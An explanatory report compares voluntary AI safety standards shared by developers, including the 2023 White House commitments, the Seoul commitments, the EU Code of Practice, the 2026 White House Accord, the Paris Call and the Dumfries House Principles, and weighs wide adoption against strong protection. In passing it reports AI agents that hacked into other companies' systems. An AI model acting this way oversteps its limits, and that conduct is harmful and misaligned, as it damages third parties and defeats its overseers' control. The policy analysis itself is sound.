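# Voluntary AI safety standards shared by several developers: wide adoption or strong protection

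## Voluntary AI safety standards and the two ways to judge them

A voluntary AI safety standard is a written requirement shared by several companies that train AI models ("developers"), each of which can legally refuse it. It might require them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to let an outside auditor inspect their safeguards. Because developers can refuse, a stricter standard may offer more protection but lose signatories. People who want such standards to succeed therefore disagree about whether to judge one by how many developers accept it or by how much harm it prevents.

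Two texts show the difficulty of combining wide adoption with strong protection. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise of internal controls and outside audits, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is far more detailed, and Meta refused to sign it. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and overreach (Kroet, 2025). xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

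Short texts do not necessarily win over every developer. The European Commission lists Microsoft and Amazon as signatories in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Neither signed the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting.

### What counts as a voluntary standard

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defines standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something. Some are technical, such as the specification of a USB-C connector or a uniform procedure for testing reliability. Others concern management, such as which team is responsible for a risk or how a company responds when a system fails. Mueller and Yoo, who favour private standards as a way to govern AI, distinguish both kinds from the lists of principles (fairness, accountability, transparency) that governments and companies issued over the past decade.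 Principles alone give an engineer very little guidance on what to do, and critics accuse companies of using them for "ethics washing", a show of concern that involves almost no commitment.

By that measure the Accord is a borderline case. It lists four layers of control but no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. A useful definition has to include texts this loose, because part of the dispute is whether they are worth having.

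Three other kinds of document are easy to mistake for a shared voluntary standard. A safety framework is a developer's own published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer can change it alone, whereas a company that wants to loosen a shared standard has to persuade the other members or publicly leave. A formal consensus standard is also voluntary, but a specialised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), develops it under fixed rules for drafting and voting. A law binds a company whether or not it agrees.

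Voluntary standards can be closely tied to law. The EU Code is voluntary, but it gives providers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the Code, a provider that does not adhere to it must demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has the same legal duties as before but one less convenient way of showing that it meets them.

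In the United States, voluntary practices often become law. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung, writing about safety standards for very advanced AI, describe a common sequence. Industry experts converge informally on good practices, and a private standards body turns some of these into a standard. Lawmakers then write that standard into regulation by reference, and international bodies try to harmonise the result across countries. The three writers describe this process as one of the main ways mandatory safety measures come about, so whoever writes a voluntary standard may be drafting a later law. They do not claim that this process is the best way to regulate a technology.

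### How formal standards bodies reach consensus

Standards bodies use "consensus" to mean a procedure, rather than the universal agreement the word suggests in everyday speech. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the procedure's usual safeguards in the US are participation open to all on equal terms, a balance among the interests represented, and a chance to appeal.

ISO's members are national standards organisations, one for each country, so companies take part through their national delegations. A committee drafts the text and then puts it to a vote of the members. The draft passes if at least two thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Where only participating members vote, the second requirement is harder to meet. If thirty countries vote, with twenty in favour and ten against, the draft meets the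 first requirement but fails the second, and it would need twenty-three votes in favour to pass.

Industry consortia vote by company. The Open Group's *Guidance on Decision-Making* gives each company one vote and requires 75 per cent of votes to approve a decision, not counting abstentions. A group may vote only after trying to reach consensus, which means the chair must make sure members consider every legitimate objection and try to resolve it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which standardised the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership, and anyone may join its mailing lists and meetings.

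Under all of these procedures, each company decides whether to adopt the standard, even if it lost the vote on the text. A dissatisfied group can also start its own standards body. In the 1990s, Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers tired of the Task Force's slow debates and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo present this as a success for competition between standards bodies. They acknowledge the concern that companies might use the same freedom to move towards whichever body writes the weakest rules, but they expect public backlash to restrain them.

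### The four elements of a standard

Two standards can share a heading and differ in nearly everything that matters. It helps to ask four things of any text:

- Coverage: which developers, which models, and which stages of a model's life (training, internal use, public release)?
- Requirement: what must a member do?
- Verification: who, other than the developer itself, checks that the member has done it?
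- Consequence: what follows if it has not?

The protection offered by a hypothetical commitment to "test new models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon" would depend on its details. If it covers only public releases, a company can run an untested model internally for months. If it requires only a test, a developer can find a dangerous result, record it and release the model anyway. An auditor whom the developer selects and pays may be less thorough than a government institute. A developer that skips the test might face no response, publication of the lapse or expulsion from the group.

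Even a standard with no penalties may have some legal effect. Mueller and Yoo note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, which could include a false claim to follow a standard. Courts may also treat adherence to a widely accepted standard as evidence of reasonable care, though not as proof.

### Notions that the debate runs together

Adoption is the number and importance of the developers that have accepted a standard. The Commission lists 21 full signatories to the EU Code, several of them small. Importance matters because a simple count would treat Meta's absence the same as a start-up's. Adoptability is how readily developers would accept a standard, given the burden of complying and the benefits of joining. A useful standard that is easy to comply with is highly adoptable, even if it has no adoption because nobody has circulated it yet. A burdensome standard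 may gather signatures because a government pressured companies to sign, but those signatures are weak evidence of how the next group of developers would respond.

In *Minimal Sufficiency and AI Governance*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Micah Beck argues that common rules spread furthest when they are as logically weak as possible while still sufficient for their necessary goals. Every extra guarantee shrinks the range of environments that can support the rules, he reasons, so provisions that are merely desirable reduce adoption and should be dropped. His model cases are the UNIX operating system and the internet protocols, but the analogy with safety rules is somewhat imperfect. A company that adopts an internet protocol can connect to everyone else who uses it, while most safety rules bring no comparable benefit. Beck's principle also requires people to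 agree on which goals are necessary. He admits that they can genuinely disagree about this, and nearly all of the argument in AI safety is about which goals are necessary.

A developer can sign a standard before carrying it out. In September, the Accord's signatories promised an internal oversight team, an external auditor and a board committee, but they set dates for these only on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed that day to form the team and hire the auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. A count of signatures in October would therefore have been a count of promises. A developer may also follow a standard that it never signed.

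Stringency, meaning how much a standard requires of its members, is separate from cost. The cost to a developer depends on the baseline, which is what it would have done without the standard. A rule that all developers must encrypt their stored models sounds strict, but it costs nothing to a company that already does so. A lenient rule can be expensive if, for instance, it prescribes a reporting format that forces a company to rebuild its records.

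Protectiveness is how much harm a standard prevents among the developers that carry it out, and it also differs from stringency. A duty to file a 300-page report on every model with an office that has no staff to read it would be onerous, but full compliance would make no one safer. Exhaustive tests before public release would do nothing about an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems during training. A short rule can protect more than either of these if it applies at the right moment, such as a requirement to cut a model's internet access during risky tests. So a developer that rejects a strict standard has not necessarily rejected much protection, and a list of the standard's demands is not enough to show that it has.

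### Why developers want a common standard at all

Safety measures take a developer's time and money, while much of the harm they prevent would fall on other people. Economists call such harm an externality. Hindustan Times recalled that, before the Accord, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. Those companies had no say in how carefully either developer tested its agents.

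An example with invented figures shows what a shared rule can change. Two developers are about to release similar models. A thorough safety test would cost each of them $4 million. A developer that tests while its rival does not also loses $6 million in sales, because the rival ships sooner. Each test prevents an expected $100 million of harm, of which the developer itself would bear only $5 million, through lawsuits and lost reputation.

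Testing alone costs a developer $10 million, including sales lost to its rival, and saves it only $5 million, so neither company tests. If both test, neither loses sales to the other, and each spends $4 million to save $5 million. A shared rule therefore leaves both companies slightly better off and the public far better off, without a law.

On the same figures, the arrangement is fragile without verification. Once the rival is committed to testing, a developer that signs and then secretly skips the test saves $4 million, gains $6 million in sales and takes on $5 million of expected harm, for a net gain of $5 million. A third developer outside the agreement could also take the members' customers while they test, so members would again lose sales by testing. And if each developer bore only $3 million of the harm, testing would cost more than it saved even if everyone did it, and developers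 would need another reason to adopt the standard.

One such attraction is a club benefit, which only members receive. For example, the Commission offers signatories of the EU Code greater legal certainty. A shared text can also make the measures themselves cheaper, because each company doesn't have to develop its own approach from scratch. O'Keefe and colleagues add that US antitrust rules give genuine standard-setting special protection, so competitors can work on safety together at less legal risk. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that some AI standards impose costs on the firms that adopt them without any immediate, tangible benefit. They put most weight on the threat of harsher regulation, along with existing liability law, as reasons for companies to accept such standards anyway.

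### Three positions and the facts that divide them

Some people would judge a standard mainly by how widely developers adopt it, because a rule cannot restrain a developer that has not accepted it, and a broad membership can tighten the rule later. Others would judge it by how much protection it provides, because a standard that every developer can accept probably requires little beyond the baseline. A third approach is to judge it by the total risk it removes, which is roughly the harm prevented across all developers that carry it out, minus any risk that moves to developers outside it.

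Holders of all three views could agree that less harm is better, and much of their disagreement is about facts. One disputed question is how quickly developers drop out as a standard gets stricter. Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code is weaker evidence on this than it seems, because Kaplan objected to legal uncertainty as well as to the scope of the measures. Clearer drafting might have addressed part of his objection without weakening the requirements. Another disputed question is how far signatories comply. If most do not, wide adoption and strict requirements are both worth little.

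The value of wide adoption also depends on how risk is spread among developers. If each adds a modest share, bringing in eight out of ten achieves a good deal. But if a single careless developer at the frontier, the limit of current capability, could cause a catastrophe alone, bringing in eight may achieve almost nothing, depending on which two stay out. Leakage, the movement of customers or risky work from members to outsiders, would make that worse. A commenter on O'Keefe and colleagues' essay, who had written an earlier report on AI standards, made the related point that standards usually spread good practice from the leading companies to everyone else but have trouble influencing the leaders themselves.

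Some designs may avoid the trade-off. A standard could set a minimum that every member must meet and leave members free to do more. Developers could also make conditional commitments, which take effect only once enough others have made them too. Whether such designs work outside theory is again an empirical question.

The hardest disagreement is over whether weak voluntary standards lead to binding law. The Accord's signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn its steps into law eventually, as ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* reported, and the sequence that O'Keefe and colleagues describe makes that somewhat plausible. If weak texts tend to become binding ones, collecting signatures first is a sensible plan. But companies can point to a voluntary text when legislators ask whether a law is needed, and if legislators accept that answer, a standard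 that every developer signed could leave the public less safe than no standard.

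## What existing multi-developer standards require and who has accepted them

Between July 2023 and December 2026, large AI developers accepted or helped to write six shared texts on safety. The loosest lists ten general principles, while the most detailed gives developers as little as two days to report some kinds of accident. Comparing the six is a rough first test of whether strict texts drive developers away. If they do, fewer major developers should have accepted the detailed ones.

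### The agreements of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted eight commitments that the Biden White House had negotiated with them. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

The main commitment was to "red-team" new models before major public releases, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it can do. Companies promised to use outside experts as well as their own staff, and to look at biological and cyber risks in particular. They also promised to guard the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of unreleased models, to report publicly on what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images. Some of the other commitments were very easy to meet, such as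 building AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which every developer would say it was already doing.

Where the commitments concerned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than any model on the market in July 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company did not have to test a model that only matched GPT-4. The commitments also did not specify a test result that would require a company to withhold a model. No outside body was responsible for checking compliance, and the commitments set no penalty. The companies intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

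The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies accepted them, and four more joined later. This was the most international group that any of the six texts has attracted, with Samsung, France's Mistral AI, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI joining the large American companies.

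On paper, the Seoul text contains the strictest promise of the six. Each company had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, stating the thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't bring the risk below its threshold.

However, each company sets its own thresholds. One developer might decide that a model becomes intolerable when it can help a novice make a known pathogen, while another might draw the line at helping experts design a new one. Both could keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. The text calls for thresholds clear enough to tell whether a model has crossed them, and for an explanation of how the company chose them. But it only requires a company to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risk. The only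 check the text guarantees is that the public can read the frameworks and complain. Researchers have since examined how far companies kept both sets of promises, though neither text provided for such a review.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code spells out much more. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, on safety and security, applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most of the small companies among the 21 full signatories train no models near that size, so the safety chapter probably requires nothing of them today.

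A developer that does train such models must assess four risks before putting one on the European market: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over the model. It must define in advance the level of risk it would accept and go ahead only if the model stays within that level. It then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI. Independent evaluators must also examine the model, unless it is demonstrably similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searches and finds no qualified evaluator.

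The rules on accidents are the most exact in any of the six texts. A developer has two days to make a first report after learning that its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights, and ten for a death.

Like the Seoul text, the Code lets the developer define acceptable risk, but under the Code a public authority sees the reasoning and can challenge it. Although the Code has no penalties of its own, the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

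### The White House Accord and its December dates

The White House Accord has four layers, according to the National Law Review. First, a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The text specifically mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unintended hacking by a model. Second, an internal team determines whether these controls work and whether anyone is fixing the problems they reveal. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator makes a similar assessment. Fourth, a committee of independent board members oversees both sets of reports. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

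The Accord covers training, which is an advance on the 2023 commitments, whose testing promise concerned public releases. Its audit is limited, however. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls operate as the company intended, but the Accord sets no minimum standard for those controls, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they run as designed.

According to the National Law Review, the text also leaves open who counts as independent and what a board must do after a bad report. The company need not publish the results, and no federal agency supervises any of this. On the day of the signing, President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). However, none of the four layers gives one company a right to inspect another.

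Besides forming the internal team and hiring the auditor, the signatories agreed on 3 December to announce by 31 December how they will put internal controls in place, CNA reported from the White House statement. They also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027. The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own minimum. A company may hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor will apply. That could be useful if the auditor helps design them, but it could also leave the first audit with very little to measure against.

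Reports differ on whether these dates are binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor, which described official deadlines under a "nonbinding accord". LaCasse cites the same Semafor article in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* but calls the deadlines binding. The White House's wording supports the nonbinding reading, at least for the board committee, which the companies "will aim" to convene by 31 January. LaCasse adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. The dates are best understood as public promises, which are still useful because outsiders can now see when a company is late.

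### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of about fifty participants, most of whom seem to have joined by video. It ended with a declaration that the French presidency calls the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Accounts differ on how many companies signed it. Libnanews (2026) wrote of seven participating companies, but that number seems to describe attendance. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which drew on a French government statement, reported that executives from seven companies took part in person or by video.

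The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies that signed on the day: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The Dutch government's copy, posted the next morning as Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists only nine. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom to the six governments on the Canadian list. Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch government explains the change. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) still counted ten companies that evening. Ten is therefore the best figure for the signing itself, but Sakana AI's position since then is uncertain.

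Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Amazon, xAI and Nvidia are also missing from both lists. Some of the companies that signed are far from the frontier of general-purpose AI. Synthesia sells AI-generated video, and Hugging Face is best known for hosting other people's models.

The wording of the developers' promises varies in strength. They "commit" to disclose what their models can do and what risks they know of, and to build mechanisms for shutting models down, "including during training and internal use". The shutdown promise is the most concrete part of the text, and it covers a stage when an accident can happen long before the public sees a model. Developers only "acknowledge" the danger of people stripping the safeguards out of a model, and only "recognize" the importance of continuous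 risk management and internal red-teaming.

The promise on independent testing has so many qualifications that it may not change much. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no outside evaluators could argue that it already complies.

Another sentence, which looks much stronger, commits the signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. It requires nothing yet in countries whose authorities have not established or recognised such a standard. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and to build a shared public repository for them. If they do, outsiders could compare developers'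 results, which none of the American texts makes possible.

Governments also accepted duties, which is unusual among these agreements. They promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation, and recognised a need to clarify who is responsible when AI causes large-scale damage.

The Canadian version of the declaration lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that urgently need results. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add one more, verification. Even with that addition, the declaration does not appoint an inspector to check what developers do. Libnanews noted that the French presidency's statement included neither a timetable nor sanctions, and BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Stanciuc reported that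 they contain no shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration toothless.

### The Dumfries House Principles

The most recent text is also the most general. In September 2026 King Charles III invited technology leaders to talks at Dumfries House in Scotland, and on 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British body that promotes transatlantic relations, published the ten principles that resulted. ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026) lists all ten. One is that prudence at the frontier is common sense, so developers should rigorously test capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. Another is that people must stay responsible for the gravest decisions, such as whether to kill someone, sentence them or refuse them medical care. Others are that AI should be safe, honest and transparent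 by design, and that those who hold power over it must be accountable.

The remaining principles mostly state broader hopes for AI, including satisfying work, better education and a fair division of benefits and burdens. They are hard to disagree with or break. Even the principle on testing does not specify who should do the tests, when, or what result should stop a release. By Mueller and Yoo's distinction, this is a list of principles rather than a standard, and its drafters seem to agree. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the Ditchley Foundation does not intend the text to prescribe a regulatory system.

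It is unclear whether the companies formally signed the principles. LaCasse, relying on the BBC, names Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft among the signatories. The Straits Times wrote only that the foundation had developed the principles with several companies. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, an Associated Press report, lists representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as attending the publication. None of these accounts mentions a penalty or check, so whether the companies signed makes little practical difference, except when counting signatories.

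### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

None of the three texts from late 2026 specifies who is competent to audit a frontier developer, or by what method. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body that might do so. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves.

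The companies initially preferred a standards body backed by the US government. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one in July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an executive order. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, attributes the collapse of that plan to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

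李 describes four tasks for SAFA. It would support third-party tests of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out what companies must do to fulfil their existing voluntary commitments, and certify independent auditors. The last two tasks could make a large difference to texts such as the Accord, which does not define "auditor". But the Accord's signatories promised to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and SAFA may not exist by then to certify them.

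The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the resources to keep up with frontier models, and they wanted SAFA to run tests in addition to CAISI's. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work.

The sharpest dispute is about coverage. SAFA would write the criteria for deciding which models need evaluation, so its founders would largely define what "frontier" means. According to 李, Meta and many developers of open-source models were expected to fall outside the first round of evaluations, but could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that this would create a barrier to entry, because competitors would have to meet rules they had little part in writing. The opposite worry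 is that if Meta stays outside, the standard will not cover one of the developers that matter most. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and holds that each company should answer for its own products. It is unclear how a private body could hold a company to its standards without that company's consent, and Stan noted that SAFA's enforcement powers remained undefined.

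A news aggregator has claimed that SAFA has launched, but this remains unconfirmed. The detailed accounts date from September and describe a working group that had not settled SAFA's membership rules or chosen its leaders. The candidates for chief executive reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under Biden. According to 李, the group had not yet approached everyone on its lists. Stan's outlet had not independently verified the original report. Until one of the three companies announces a launch, SAFA is best treated as a plan.

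### Did stricter texts draw fewer signatories?

The table sets out the six agreements. It leaves out SAFA, which has no known members or rules yet.

| Agreement | Signatories | Notable absentees | Specific duties | Verification | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | xAI | Red-teaming before major releases; security for unreleased weights; public reports on capabilities and limits | No outside checker | None stated |
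| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 at first, later 20, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | Alibaba, DeepSeek | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds; do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | Public can read the frameworks | None stated |
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | 21 in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta | Assess four named risks before release; report on each model; report serious incidents within set numbers of days | AI Office receives reports; independent evaluators, with exceptions | None in the Code; fines under the AI Act, which binds non-signatories too |
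| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft | Monitor models in training and deployment; internal team; outside auditor; board committee | Auditor that the company hires; no duty to publish | None stated |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | 10 on the day, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI; 9 on a later list | Amazon, Google, Meta, xAI | Disclose capabilities and known risks; build shutdown mechanisms; publish non-sensitive evaluation results | Independent evaluators "where appropriate" | None stated |
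| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to press reports | Uncertain; reports do not name Amazon, Meta or xAI | Rigorous tests of capabilities that could cause grave harm; human responsibility for the gravest decisions | None reported | None reported |

The EU Code is the most demanding text and has the most full signatories, while the one-page Accord has six. This is the opposite of what you would expect from a trade-off between wide adoption and strong protection. But the Code is open to any provider, including very small ones, whereas the Accord came out of a single meeting at the White House.

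A fairer comparison follows the same companies through all six texts, using the seven large American developers that appear most often (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI). Six of them accepted the 2023 commitments; the seventh, xAI, had only just been founded. All seven accepted the Seoul text. Five accepted the whole EU Code, and six accepted its safety chapter. Five accepted the Accord, three the Paris Call and apparently four the Dumfries House Principles. More of these companies therefore accepted the EU Code, the strictest text, than accepted the Paris Call or the Dumfries House Principles, two of the loosest.

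The burden of the safety measures is also unlikely to explain why individual companies did not sign particular standards, because each company had already accepted more demanding measures. Google accepted the EU Code, with its reports and deadlines, but did not sign the much less demanding Paris Call. Amazon accepted the Code but signed neither the Accord nor the Paris Call. Microsoft signed the Code and the Paris Call but not the Accord.

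The clearest refusals over the content of a text both concern the EU Code. Meta rejected all of it, and xAI rejected two chapters, calling the copyright provisions an overreach. Since 2023 Meta has signed the three texts that let each company design its own controls (the 2023 commitments, the Seoul text and the Accord) and has stayed out of the two that give public authorities a role in checking those controls. This fits Zuckerberg's stated view well and suggests that Meta may care more about who judges its safety measures than about how much work they involve. But Meta is only one company, and it may not have applied the same reasoning every time.

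This evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion, because it covers only six texts and the same few companies decide the outcome each time. If Google and Amazon had signed the Paris Call, its score would have risen from three to five and the pattern would look quite different.

Unlike the other texts, the EU Code also gave developers an easier way to show compliance with the AI Act. Its high score might mean that developers don't mind strict rules, or equally that they dislike them but accepted them for this benefit. In the second case, fewer developers would probably have accepted an equally strict text without a law behind it.

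Political pressure distorts the count in the other direction. A chief executive who has come to the White House to meet the president has reasons to sign that have little to do with the commitments themselves. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon attended without signing, but the pressure may have led others to sign. A royal invitation applies gentler pressure. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that there was a certain cachet to coming to Buckingham Palace. Guest lists also affect the count, because a company that did not sign may have refused, may have been waiting for its lawyers to finish reading the text, or may never have been asked.

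Published agreements are also weak evidence of how strictness affects membership, because the people who write them usually want signatures and can guess what companies will accept. Suppose a strict draft would attract four developers, and its hosts soften it until ten are willing to sign. Outsiders then see a mild text with ten names and never learn that the strict draft would have lost six of them. If every host did this, the published agreements would show no link between strictness and membership even if the link was strong. The Paris Call's heavily qualified promise on independent testing looks like a result of such bargaining, though no public record of the negotiations confirms it.

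The EU Code comes closest to a controlled comparison because companies could accept its three chapters separately, and all three had the same host, date and underlying law. Among the seven large developers, the safety and security chapter gained one more acceptance than either the transparency or the copyright chapter. The additional acceptance came from xAI, which accepted the safety rules but objected to other parts of the Code. One company's choice can't settle the general question.

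## The case for judging a standard by how many developers accept it

People who judge a standard mainly by its adoption argue that it can do very little unless developers sign it. They don't have to believe that weak rules are good. They give four main reasons for putting adoption first. A strict rule that only careful developers accept doesn't change what careless ones do. A company that binds itself alone falls behind its rivals and may abandon its commitment. A common text lets outsiders compare companies. And when a whole industry shares a practice, lawmakers can see that it is workable.

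### Reaching the least careful developers

Suppose a standard requires weeks of outside testing before every release, and the only developers that accept it are three that already pay for such testing. Very little changes, and a fourth developer that tests nothing carries on as before. A much softer rule, such as a day of basic tests for dangerous biological knowledge, would change what the fourth developer does if it signed. Its first safeguards would probably be cheap and would catch the most obvious dangers, so on this view a standard improves safety most by bringing in developers that have no safeguards yet.

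The spread of safety frameworks gives this argument some support. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Other companies took longer. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the AI policy writer Peter Wildeford listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 (Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*). The Seoul commitments had set that summit as their deadline. Some of these companies might have published anyway, but the timing suggests that a shared promise with a deadline led developers to act when Anthropic's example had not.

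The same history also supports judging a standard by how strongly it protects. The later companies had something to copy because one developer had already written a demanding policy without waiting for anyone else. A careless developer can also accept a weak standard and remain just as careless, by publishing a framework with thresholds so high that no model will ever reach them. And a strict rule that binds only careful developers may still cover a large share of the risk if they build the most capable models.

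### Why one developer's restraint may not last

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model in which several teams of developers race to build the first AI, which the researchers assume will be powerful enough to transform the world. Each team can improve its chance of finishing first by skimping on safety precautions. At the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own choice, more teams or more enmity between them can increase the danger of a disaster, especially if taking risks matters more than skill.

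An example with invented figures, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Two equally skilled teams are racing, and whichever takes fewer precautions finishes first. Each values a safe win of its own at 100 points, a safe win by its rival at 60 and a disaster at zero. If both take enough precautions to make the finished AI 90 per cent likely to be safe, each has an even chance of winning. A safe outcome is then worth 80 points on average, and a 90 per cent chance of one is worth 72. If one team cuts its precautions until its AI is 85 per cent likely to be safe, it is certain to finish first, and its expected score rises to 85. Its rival then does better by cutting to 80 per cent, and the two keep cutting in turn until both are far less careful than either wanted to be.

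Enmity gives teams a reason to cut precautions because it makes losing worse. If each team valued the other's safe win at 100 points, as much as its own, cutting precautions would lower its expected score from 90 to 85.

Suppose one of the two teams binds itself to 90 per cent. Its rival can win by being slightly less careful, so the rival stops at 85 per cent. One team's restraint then works quite well, even though that team loses the race. But if there is a third team of equal skill, the two unbound teams undercut each other just as before. On these assumptions a rule has to bind every developer but one before it does much good, which is a strong argument for wide adoption. The assumptions are generous, though, because they require the last developer to understand the danger and want to avoid it. They also ignore differences in skill. A developer with a long lead could be careful without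 losing the race, whatever the others did.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield call the race to the bottom on safety a collective action problem (quoted in Felstead, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). All the developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes defecting is in its own interest. If beliefs are part of the problem, a widely accepted standard could help even without penalties, as long as its members have good reason to expect one another to comply.

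### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's safety framework used to contain a prominent promise by a single company to restrain itself. The version in force from May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), described itself as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk to an acceptable level. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place in time, it would have to pause.

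An exception allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the pause pledge. Anthropic's stated reason is that the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

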